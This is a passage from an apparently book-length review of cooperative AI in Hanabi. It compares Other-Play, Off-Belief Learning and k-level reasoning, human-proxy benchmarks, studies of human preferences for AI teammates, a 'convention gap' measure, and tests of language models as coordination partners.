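Teams kept their points when they lost their last life. Both averages would have been much lower under the strict rules, which score such games as zero. Even if every surviving team had scored 25, the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 for Other-Play and 3.75 for self-play.

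The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 deals, the same on two and lower on three. Hu and colleagues excluded the ties and report *p* = .004. Counting the ties as lower scores would give about .02, so chance is an unlikely explanation either way.

It's less certain that Other-Play itself made the difference. The researchers tested only one bot of each kind. They downloaded the self-play bot but trained the Other-Play bot themselves, with twice the usual hardware for generating games and with the extra prediction task. A fairer comparison would use two bots whose training differed only in the recolouring. The score of 15.75 is also close to the roughly 15 points that an earlier hand-coded agent, designed to play well with humans, had scored with other people.

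### What recolouring cannot remove

Other-Play stops agents from treating interchangeable things, such as colours, differently, but it doesn't rule out private codes that treat them alike. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code still works when the colours are swapped, but a new partner could not guess it.

Other-Play also allows conventions based on numbers, because the numbers in Hanabi are not interchangeable. Every pile starts with a 1, and each colour has three 1s but only one 5. Agents trained with Other-Play usually point out a playable card by its number.

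The designer must also specify the symmetries for the algorithm. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but finding the symmetries of an arbitrary environment is computationally hard (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*).

### Off-Belief Learning: read the past literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, took a different approach that needs no list of symmetries. Their agent makes separate assumptions about its partner's past and future actions. It interprets everything the partner has already done as if a fixed policy *π*₀ had chosen it. It expects everyone to follow *π*₁, the policy it is learning, from now on. If *h* is everything the player has seen so far, the value of an action *a* is

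*Q*(*a* | *h*) = E[*r* + *V*(*π*₁)], with the hidden cards drawn from *B*(*π*₀, *h*)

*B*(*π*₀, *h*) gives the probability of each possible hand if *π*₀ had chosen all the past actions. The immediate reward is *r*, and *V*(*π*₁) is the expected score for the rest of the game if everyone follows *π*₁.

At the first level, *π*₀ acts completely at random. If it hints that a card is green, the card is still green. But its choice of hint gives no further information, because it would have been just as likely to give that hint if the card were useless. Hu and colleagues call the resulting policy *grounded*, since it relies only on what the rules of the game reveal.

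A small game shows why the two assumptions need to differ. As in the Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and the pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Here, Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points.

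Self-play agents use the lamp and score 10 with their own copies, but agents from separate runs score 10 or −10, depending on whether they happen to agree on what the lamp means. Bob trained with Off-Belief Learning assumes that Alice set the lamp at random, so he expects a guess to score 0 on average and takes the 0.5 instead. Alice expects this, so she values using the lamp at 0.5, ending the game at 1, and removing the barrier at 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier, and the pair scores 5 even if the agents come from separate training runs.

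In theory, every run of Off-Belief Learning produces the same policy. On the last move of the game, the value of each action depends only on *B*, which *π*₀ fixes. Those values determine the policy for the last move, which determines the values for the move before it, and so on back to the start. Self-play has no such fixed starting point, because the meaning of a hint depends on the policy the agents are still learning.

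Hanabi has too many situations for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a network on games played by random agents to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player had seen. During training, the learning agent repeatedly replaced its real hand with one drawn from this network, simulated its own action and its partner's reply from that position, and learned from the result.

### One hint at two levels

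The process can be repeated, with the level 1 policy serving as *π*₀ for level 2, and so on. At each level, the agent interprets past actions as if the policy from the level below had chosen them.

Suppose the red, blue and green piles each have a 1, the other two are empty, and a player hears "your leftmost card is a 2". According to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020), which gives a similar example, most people would assume the card is playable, even though the hint doesn't mention its colour. Six of the ten 2s in the deck would fit on a pile, so if the player can't see any 2s elsewhere, the chance that the card is playable is 60% based on the hint alone.

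At level 1, the chance that the card is playable stays at 60%, because a random partner would point out an unplayable 2 as readily as a playable one. Playing the card would carry a 40% risk of losing a life, so the player would probably wait to learn its colour. When giving hints, the player expects its partner to be just as literal. It will still tend to choose hints that help, so it will point out playable cards more often than unplayable ones.

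The level 2 player makes use of this tendency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level 1 partner would give this hint 30% of the time if the card were playable and 5% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the card is playable is then

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.20 = 90%

The level 2 player can play the card after one hint instead of two. It can also give such hints itself, since it expects its partner to understand them the same way. This convention grew out of the hint's literal value rather than an accident of training.

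The player's estimate of the partner doesn't need to be very accurate. In this example, the partner is six times as likely to give the hint when the card is playable, but a ratio of about 2.7 would be enough for a player willing to act on an 80% chance that it is. A private colour code leaves much less room for error, because a partner who doesn't share it may give the hint just as often when the newest card is unplayable as when it is playable.

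Hu and colleagues trained each level five times. They also trained Other-Play agents with the same network design.

| Method | With own copy | With an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 points without any conventions, and players knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. The higher levels add about 3 points because agents also draw conclusions from their partner's choices. Fukushima and Puphal report that the agents' measured reliance on convention rises with every level. The loss from changing partners also rises, from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4, probably because small differences between runs build up from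 level to level. This is still much less than the 2.37 points lost with Other-Play.

Off-Belief Learning does not replace Other-Play in every game. It is guaranteed to reach a single result only when players take turns. If two players each choose one lever at the same time, there are no past actions to interpret, and the method is the same as self-play. The designer can avoid this by treating the choices as successive turns, with each choice hidden from the other player, but the order of the turns may affect the result.

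### How k-level reasoning differs

*K-level reasoning*, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also starts with a random player and builds up in levels. Each level learns a best response to the level below, so it expects its partner to keep acting like that lower level. A level-1 player therefore expects its partner to act at random for the rest of the game. In the game with the lamp and the barrier, the k-level Alice ends the game for 1 point, because a random Bob would ignore anything she showed him.

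This slows progress in Hanabi. In the Other-Play study, Hu and colleagues trained ten levels one after another, and no level averaged more than 7 points with agents from other runs. A stronger version in the Off-Belief study reached 17.17.

Cui and colleagues found that training the levels one after another was part of the problem, because each level adapted too closely to the quirks of a finished agent and developed arbitrary codes. They instead trained all the levels at once, so each level's partner was still changing. They then added an agent trained as a best response to the whole hierarchy, with most weight on the top two levels. They report that this approach matches or beats Off-Belief Learning on several measures. It also needs neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can start from imagined hands.

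### A partner model without data

All three methods model the partner without using human games, which Maia and the Overcooked clones needed. An Other-Play agent assumes only that its partner cannot know which of several interchangeable options the agent will choose. An Off-Belief agent assumes that hints are true, that its partner will act sensibly from now on, and, at higher levels, that its partner chose earlier hints because they were useful.

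Such assumptions can apply to a partner nobody has observed, but they are most accurate when the partner comes from the same algorithm. Two designers who both use level 4 of Off-Belief Learning have agreed on a procedure that determines what "red" means, without agreeing on the meaning directly.

Yu and colleagues object that agents trained with these methods cooperate well with partners from the same method but poorly with others, a weakness that cross-play within one method cannot reveal. Hu and colleagues' results in the Off-Belief study partly support this. They built a Color Bot, which points out playable cards by colour, and a Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent that does so by number. Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with the Rank Bot but only 4.05 with the Color Bot. Level 4 Off-Belief agents were more adaptable, averaging 21.78 with the Color Bot and 14.46 with the Rank Bot. Although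 the extra levels improved cross-play, they lowered the score with the Rank Bot, which had been 15.99 at level 2.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much an agent's success depends on its partner's similarity to the one it trained with. They paired 30 self-play agents in all 900 combinations and calculated how often each new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. A self-play agent in effect uses its training partner as its model of any new partner, so this suggests that every improvement in the model's accuracy helps. This is only a correlation, though, and in chess average accuracy seemed to predict success less well.

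They then made the training partner less predictable by replacing 20% of its moves with random ones near the end of training. Average scores rose for all three self-play methods, whether agents played with partners from the same method or from the other two. SAD's average score with agents from the other methods rose from 11.32 to 13.19. As in Overcooked, varied experience helped even though the agents knew no more about their partners.

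Agents can also score well in cross-play by avoiding the difficult part of the game. In the Other-Play study, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, which averaged about 20 points with each other. The two populations used colour hints in incompatible ways, but they gave so few that the mismatch hardly mattered. The researchers found these agents hard for people to play with.

In the test with 20 people, the self-play bot averaged 9.15 points. It had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, which was not far below the typical Other-Play score in cross-play.

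Hu and colleagues conclude from the Off-Belief results that progress with independently trained agents carries over to human partners, but they tested this with a model cloned from human games, not with people. The level 4 agent averaged 16.76 points with the clone, about twice the Other-Play score but 7 points less than it scored with agents trained by its own method.

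## Hanabi with human and human-like partners

Hu and colleagues tested Off-Belief Learning with an unreleased clone of human players, so other researchers could not try their own agents with the same partner. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge as a common test. They built proxies for human Hanabi players from a large collection of human games and host them on a server, where other researchers' agents can play with them.

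Entrants register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 two-player games, so they can't tune an agent to the proxies by trial and error. The organisers released only 1,858 human two-player games for training, less than 2% of their collection, to encourage methods that need little human data.

### Turning a clone into a sturdier proxy

The full collection has 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, an online Hanabi site. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a documented family of strategies that they learn and combine as they improve. For example, a player whose partner is about to discard a 5 gives a hint to save it, because each colour has only one 5.

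Dizdarević and colleagues began with behaviour cloning, using a network that uses everything the player has seen and done so far. The two clones they selected averaged about 19.5 and 19 points when each was paired with a copy of itself, but they lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of games. A clone learns only from positions that people reached, so one odd move can lead to a position with few human examples, where its next move is likely to be worse.

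The researchers then trained each clone further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone. This training minimises

*L* = (1 − *λ*) · *L*_RL + *λ* · *D*

*L*_RL is the ordinary loss for reinforcement learning, which pushes the agent towards higher scores. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's move probabilities have drifted from the clone's:

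*D* = Σₐ *π*_clone(*a*) · ln[*π*_clone(*a*) / *π*_proxy(*a*)]

Suppose the clone gives two moves a probability of 50% each. *D* is 0.51 if the proxy shifts to 90% and 10%, and 1.61 if it shifts to 99% and 1%. The proxy can therefore favour the better of two human-like moves with a modest penalty, but the penalty is much larger if it almost rules one out. The weight *λ* was 0.3 for one two-player proxy and 0.2 for the other.

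The finished proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points with their own copies and lost all their lives in no more than 0.1% of games.

To find out how much the penalty mattered, Dizdarević and colleagues repeated the second stage on another clone with different penalty weights. The table shows how often each version's most probable move matched the human's in games it had not seen, and how well it did in 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

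| Weight *λ* | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games with all lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Starting from human data is not enough to keep an agent's conventions human. The clone predicted 67.4% of moves. Trained without the penalty, the agent started as an exact copy of the clone but lost about half of what it had learned about human play. It became a reliable partner for its own copy but a poor one for the clone.

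### How closely the proxies resemble people

On held-out games, the two proxies predicted 63% of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their clones. The human's move was among the proxy's top four choices, out of 20 possible actions, 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. When a hint token was available, people used it on 47% of turns and the proxies on 45% and 48%.

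The researchers reviewed one of the proxies' games move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-Group conventions. Most of the mistakes came from confusing one convention with another, which the researchers considered human-like.

These checks all use games where both players share the same conventions. An entrant's agent usually doesn't share them, so the proxy will often receive hints that don't fit its conventions. The proxy's network can take earlier moves into account and respond differently after a strange one, but the checks don't show whether it responds as a person would.

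### Scores with two-player proxies

The next table shows the first results and the share of the available gain that each method achieved, which is (*M* − *S*) / (*G* − *S*) in the earlier notation. Here *S* is the self-play agent's score of 10.16 points, and *G* is the score of 22.59 points for an agent trained as the best response to a clone made from the full collection.

| Method | Human games used | Mean score | Median score | Share of the gap closed |
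|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Public set | 2.12 | 0 | −65% |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 0% |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | Public set | 12.76 | 15 | 21% |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 30% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 31% |
| Best response to a clone | Public set | 19.41 | 20 | 74% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 88% |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 23 | 100% |

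Off-Belief Learning, the most successful method without access to the full collection, used no human games. With these proxies, its general assumptions about partners worked better than a model learned from the public games. It scored 1.63 points higher than the best response to the small clone, a lead too large to be explained by luck with the cards. Scores range from 0 to 25, so with averages this high, the standard error over 1,000 games can't exceed about 0.33 for either agent, and the lead is at least 3.7 times the standard error of the difference.

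The percentages are less certain than the scores because the self-play baseline comes from one training run, and self-play runs can produce very different codes. If another run had scored 13 points, the best response to the small clone would have closed 67% of the gap instead of 74%, and Off-Belief Learning 84% instead of 88%.

Additional human data improved the best-response agent, but most of the gain over self-play came with the smaller dataset. The clone trained on the public games predicted 46% of held-out human moves, and the clone trained on the full collection predicted 67%. The agent trained with the less accurate clone scored 9.25 points more than the self-play agent, and training with the more accurate clone added another 3.18 points.

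An inexact model of the partner did much less harm in Hanabi than in chess, where it removed most of EXP's advantage. This is possibly because EXP relied on predicting particular replies, while the best-response agent practised with its model. Carroll and colleagues' planner and model-trained agent differed in the same way.

Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than it had in Overcooked. Its agent trained with 144 partners, made up of four versions of each of 36 self-play agents. In Hanabi, these amount to 36 sets of private codes, and there is no reason to expect any of them to resemble the H-Group conventions. The researchers trained only one such agent, so another run might have done better or worse.

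Other-Play's median is 5 points higher than its mean, which suggests that its teams tended either to do well or to lose all their lives. If the surviving teams averaged 20 points, about 30% of games must have ended with a score of zero.

### Why the best predictor was the worst partner

Entrants can also have their agents predict human players' moves in games the organisers keep private. The score is cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to the move the person made. Lower scores are better, and an agent that gave all 20 actions the same probability would score 3.0.

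The small clone had both the lowest cross-entropy (0.86) and the lowest team score of the entrants. The best response to that clone scored 17 points more with the proxies, even though its cross-entropy was 10.82, far worse than guessing.

Cross-entropy exaggerates the difference in one respect, because it heavily penalises an agent for being confident in a move the human did not make. A value of 10.82 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.002% for the human's move. Yet the best-response agents' most probable move matched the human's 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the clones.

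The test measures how well the agent predicts what a person would do in its place, but a good partner needs to choose moves that work well with a person. If the agent finds a safer move than most people would, the team benefits but the move counts as a prediction error. The best response's cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence of how well it models its partner. It learned about human play from the clone, which was its partner during training.

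Copying people is also risky because the game ends after three mistakes. A two-player game on hanab.live lasts about 66 turns, or 33 for each player. An agent that wrongly played a card on 10% of its turns would lose all three lives in about 65% of full-length games, even with a perfect partner. With an error rate of 2%, it would lose them all in only about 3% of games. A clone can therefore play correctly on most turns and still lose all its lives in most games, as the small clone's median score of zero shows.

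Penalised self-play corrected many of these mistakes. It raised the small clone's score from 2.12 to 12.76 while its cross-entropy rose only from 0.86 to 0.96. It was still much less effective than training a best response, perhaps because the agent practised with a copy of itself, and both could drift away from human play together.

### Three players reverse the order

Dizdarević and colleagues also built proxies from 46,525 three-player games and released 1,221 of those games. Among the agents trained for the three-player game, the clone improved by penalised self-play came first with 14.03 points. Other-Play scored 12.87, the best response to a clone 11.89, Fictitious Co-Play 11.55 and self-play 6.34. The best response to a clone closed only 45% of the gap between self-play and the best response to the full-data clone, which scored 18.80. With two players, it had closed 74%. The researchers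 had no trained three-player version of Off-Belief Learning to test.

The poor quality of the three-player clones probably explains much of the reversal. Even the clones from the full collection lost all their lives in 66% and 76% of games with their own copies. An agent that trains with such partners practises largely in games that are going badly, and what it learns may not help much with a competent team. In penalised self-play, the clone only restrains the agent's style, and the agent's partners improve as it does. A weak partner model can therefore be more useful as a guide to conventions than as a training partner.

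### One community's way of playing

The proxies represent H-Group players, who share a published system of conventions that many people who play Hanabi at home have never heard of. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that these players combine the conventions in different ways, so the data contain a variety of styles, but only within that system.

The games also have unusually high scores. They average 23.09 points, whereas *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs on the same site. The lowest score in the collection is 1, so games that scored zero seem to be missing. Another source of bias, described in *The Hanabi Challenge*, is that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. A proxy trained on such records has few examples to learn from of how people behave when a team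 is failing, which often happens with an unfamiliar AI partner.

Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies in games with people, which they call the ultimate validation. The challenge (AH2AC2) has a public leaderboard, so newer entries may have beaten these first scores.

### Similar scores, but a clear favourite

People may also judge a partner by more than the score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The researchers chose the strongest available agent of each kind. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because it was trained to play with unfamiliar partners.

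After a practice game, 29 adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. Which agent came first varied between participants. The players rated each game on 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and compared the two partners directly at the end.

The choice of agent made no significant difference to the score (*p* = .71). This does not prove that the agents were equally good, because individual results varied widely. One person's total over three games differed by 57 points between the two partners. People scored higher in their second set of games (*p* = .009), probably because they were learning.

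Players clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable and the better Hanabi player. Mental effort was the only measure on which neither agent came out ahead, and the comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

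Three players reached a high score of 24 points in a game with Other-Play, but all three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced gave Other-Play lower ratings than the ten less experienced players did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes difficult. Human players also usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, whereas Other-Play is designed for a partner who has trained to play with strangers.

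The study had no human partner as a benchmark. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment with a human benchmark, in which 94 people played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The experiment was designed to develop questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems.

The 2021 study tested only one agent of each kind, so it couldn't show whether people disliked learned agents in general or just that one. A larger experiment suggests it was just that one. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, collected ratings from 241 people. Off-Belief Learning agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, and Other-Play was again rated poorly. The team's score only weakly predicted how people rated their partner. Off-Belief Learning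 also scored well above Other-Play when paired with the challenge's proxies, so the proxy scores and people's opinions agree in this comparison.

### The convention gap

Players may find an agent hard to understand because its hints tell them no more than their literal content. *The Convention Gap* proposes a way to detect whether the partner's choices convey more than that. For every card played, the researchers calculate the probability that it would fail if the player knew only the hints and the visible cards. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the proportion of plays that failed:

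gap = (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ − (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ

*N* is the number of cards played, *p*ᵢ is the literal probability that play *i* fails, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a player knows that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1, and has no hints about the other cards in hand. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3. After the player rules out the copies they can see, eight possible cards remain, and only one red 2 and two blue 4s are playable. The literal probability of failure is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in such positions failed only 20% of the time, the gap between the literal probability and the actual failure rate would be 42.5 percentage points.

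The researchers prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal. The last condition means that the partner would have been equally likely to choose the same hint with any hand that fits it. The choice therefore gives no reason to favour one of those hands over another, and simple counting gives the correct odds.

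If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap means the partner's choices carried extra information. Despite the measure's name, this information need not come from a shared convention, because a partner who simply tends to point out playable cards will also produce a positive gap.

The researchers applied the measure to 425 games between people on hanab.live, 2,040 games people played with AI partners, and 4,900 simulated games between AI agents.

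| Who played the cards | Literal risk of failure | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) | Plays with no literal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with a human partner | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42.1% |
| People, with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35.1% |
| AI agents, with an AI partner | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 81.7% |

People who played with other people took considerable risks by the literal odds, but their plays rarely failed. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, 15.6% of their plays would have failed, three times as many as actually did. They evidently knew more about their cards than the literal content of the hints.

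The result for AI pairs is less general than it looks because the seven agents were simple rule-based programs, and four of them only played cards that were certain to fit, so their gap is always zero. The three kinds of game also came from different sites and groups of players, so the difference between 26.2 and 16.4 points does not cleanly measure what people lose by playing with an AI.

### The same players with different partners

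Comparing the AI partners with one another is more reliable, because Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, who recorded the games for a study published in 2017, assigned the partner for each game at random. All three agents followed hand-written rules. *Outer* tells its partner something new, starting with playable cards. *Intentional* chooses what the person should do with each card, predicts how they would react to each possible hint, and avoids hints that would lead to the wrong action. *Full* chooses hints the same way and also treats the person's hints as requests to play or discard.

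| AI partner | Literal risk of the cards people played | Human failures | Convention gap (points) | Failures when people played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |

People took about the same literal risk with every partner, but they failed roughly twice as often with Outer as with Full or Intentional. When the researchers compared the same person's games with different partners, the gap between literal risk and failure rate was 16 to 20 points larger with Full or Intentional than with Outer.

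Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand (39.0%) than Full's (36.5%) or Intentional's (36.2%). But only 43.5% of the cards Outer pointed out were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. People seem to have taken a hint as a suggestion to play, which was often a mistake with Outer.

Intentional's prediction of how a person will react to a hint is a very crude partner model, not based on human data. Outer also differs from Intentional in other rules, so the model may not explain the whole drop from 34.4% to 17.6%. Still, these games with people are evidence that even a rough model of how a partner interprets hints can be associated with far fewer mistakes.

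Familiar habits can also mislead people when their partner doesn't share them. When human pairs played cards that no hint had pointed out, 22.3% of those plays failed, compared with 68.5% expected from the literal odds. When people played such cards with AI partners, 84.3% failed, compared with 72.2% expected. These plays were only about 5% of the total in both groups. People may have been reading meaning into the AI's silence, though the data can't confirm that.

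Two of the 228 participants contributed 53% of the human plays with AI partners. When the researchers gave each participant equal weight, the gap fell only from 16.4 to 14.6 points, and Full and Intentional still did better than Outer.

### What the measure finds in Off-Belief agents

The researchers also ran the published Off-Belief Learning agents, with 1,000 games for each level paired with its own copy.

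| Level | Literal risk of failure | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

One would expect this pattern if agents at each higher level infer more from their partner's choice of hint. Agents at level 2 and above play riskier-looking cards than level 1 agents but fail less often. The level 5 agents' gap is close to that of human pairs, so a large gap is not unique to people. The researchers used only one trained agent per level, so the exact values could differ in another run.

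A larger gap doesn't always mean better play. On its own plays, Full had a gap of 16.9 points and failed 15.4% of the time, while Intentional and Outer played almost only cards that were certain to be playable and hardly ever failed. A gap near zero can also result from errors that cancel out. When a level 1 agent moved first in games with a level 5 partner, its overall gap was only 0.1 points because small positive gaps on other cards offset a gap of −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed out.

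The Off-Belief agents played these games only with one another. People in the study played only with three rule-based partners, so it is unknown whether a person can infer as much from a level 4 agent's hints as a copy of that agent can.

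## Language models as partners

The agents described so far each learned one game or followed rules written for it. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and can play a new game from a written description. Its training text includes much about how people think and play, so it might understand a human partner without any training in the game.

### DeepSeek-R1 in the Hanabi challenge

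Dizdarević and colleagues tested this in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers). R1 played Hanabi with the human proxies and had no extra training in the game. One prompt described only the current state of the game, while the other also described the H-Group conventions, which the proxies follow.

| Prompt | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
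|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game state only | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Game state and conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |

In the two-player game, R1 with the conventions scored about the same as the self-play agent (10.16) and less than half as much as Off-Belief Learning (21.04).

The written conventions are a text model of the partner. They give rules, such as when a hint means that a card needs saving, rather than a probability for every move, as a cloned player does. R1 had to infer which rule applied. The conventions require no recorded games, but they can't show how often players break the rules or which rules a particular partner prefers.

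Adding the text raised the two-player score by 4.48 points, or 26% of the gap between the basic prompt and the gold standard of 22.59. R1 played only 100 games with each prompt, but the difference is at least 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

Even with the conventions, R1's median score in two-player games was zero, which means its team lost all its lives in more than half of them. Its average was 9.91, so the remaining games must have averaged at least 20 points. R1 could therefore play well with the proxies, but it usually made the three mistakes that end a game.

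With three players, the conventions added only 0.24 points, far too little to distinguish from chance. R1's average was slightly higher than the 14.03 of the best agent trained for the three-player game, but with 100 games the standard error could be as large as 1.2 points, so that lead isn't reliable either. It is unclear why R1 did so much better with three players than with two.

### A stronger teammate can raise the score

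Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in Hanabi teams of two to five players. The strongest, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Each model played ten games per team size with copies of itself. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so the scores are not comparable with those from the proxies.

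Reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points and the other models less than 10. The best averaged between 15 and 18, depending on the number of players.

The researchers then added one Grok 3 Mini to teams of o4-mini. Teams made up entirely of Grok 3 Mini had averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up entirely of o4-mini had averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two. In the five-player game, Grok 3 Mini took only one turn in five but raised the score by about 1.7 points, almost half of the average gap between the models.

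Here the stronger player was also the better partner, and the mixed teams avoided the sharp drop in score that is common when separately trained self-play agents are paired. Language models learn from much the same human writing, which may be why these two had no private conventions that could conflict. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models in a small number of games, and they call the evidence preliminary.

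Part of Grok 3 Mini's advantage probably came from better bookkeeping. In the mixed teams, each model had to keep its own notes on what every player knew about their cards. When a program supplied this information instead, Grok 3 Mini scored about 2.1 points more and o4-mini about 3.7 more, which reduced the gap between them from 3.6 points to about 2. Keeping track of the cards makes a teammate useful in Hanabi, but it is a different skill from understanding a partner.

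A written model of a partner is useful only if the language model can apply it. As with R1, written help did not benefit every player. One prompt added general Hanabi strategy, a list of what each card could still be, and instructions to calculate probabilities. It helped most reasoning models but lowered the scores of nearly all the others, by an average of 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Training in the game can also make up for a lack of general ability. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on ratings of Hanabi moves. Its score rose by 7.5 points, which put it 4.2 points above GPT-4.1, the best model without long reasoning.

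*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at how well models understand each other. Five copies of a model played together. Whenever one gave a hint, it wrote its reason and predicted how its partner would interpret the hint. The partner then wrote its actual interpretation, and another language model judged how well these statements matched.

Across 14 models, the game score correlated at 0.76 with how well players understood the reason for a hint, and at 0.58 with how well the hint's giver predicted the interpretation. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. The difference only weakly supports this, because 14 models are too few to separate two such correlations. Both correlations may also arise simply because more capable models do better at the game and the written questions.

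### When newer models choose an arbitrary code

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in nine small games. In one, taken from the Off-Belief Learning study, Alice can use a lamp to signal "cat" or "dog" to Bob without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the barrier.

A correct guess by Bob gains 10 points, and a wrong one loses 10. If *p* is the probability that he reads the lamp as Alice intends, signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 when Bob guesses. Removing the barrier is always worth 5, so Alice should use the lamp only if *p* is above 75%. With an unfamiliar partner and two equally good codes, *p* is close to 50%.

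Pairs of different models nevertheless averaged well below 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro always used the lit lamp to mean "cat", so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. In one game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but it used the lamp anyway. GPT-5.2 took a lit lamp to mean "dog", and the pair lost 10 points.

The researchers also asked each model for a move 100 times in the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signal conveyed nothing. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the barrier as Alice, and as Bob they did not guess from the lamp. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has about a trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as Qwen3-14B, but was a much worse partner.

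More reasoning didn't reliably help. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini did worse when they reasoned for longer, because they more often wrongly assumed a shared convention. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The small models may have succeeded without a secure understanding of the problem. When the researchers told them that their partner was an identical copy, the models removed the barrier after seeing a dog about 50% of the time, down from over 95%. They also removed it less often when the lamp's two settings became a red light and a blue light, although the payoffs stayed the same.

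GPT-5.2 reacted even more strongly when told that its partner was a copy of itself. It removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the lamp on in all other cases. It behaved as if a copy would find the same code natural, although it had no consistent code of its own.

Hayler and colleagues found similar mistakes in a reduced version of Hanabi. In a common failure, the player who received a hint assumed that every card pointed out would eventually be playable. This is a well-known human convention, but the partner was not following it. Knowing how humans play is therefore a disadvantage when only one partner relies on that knowledge.

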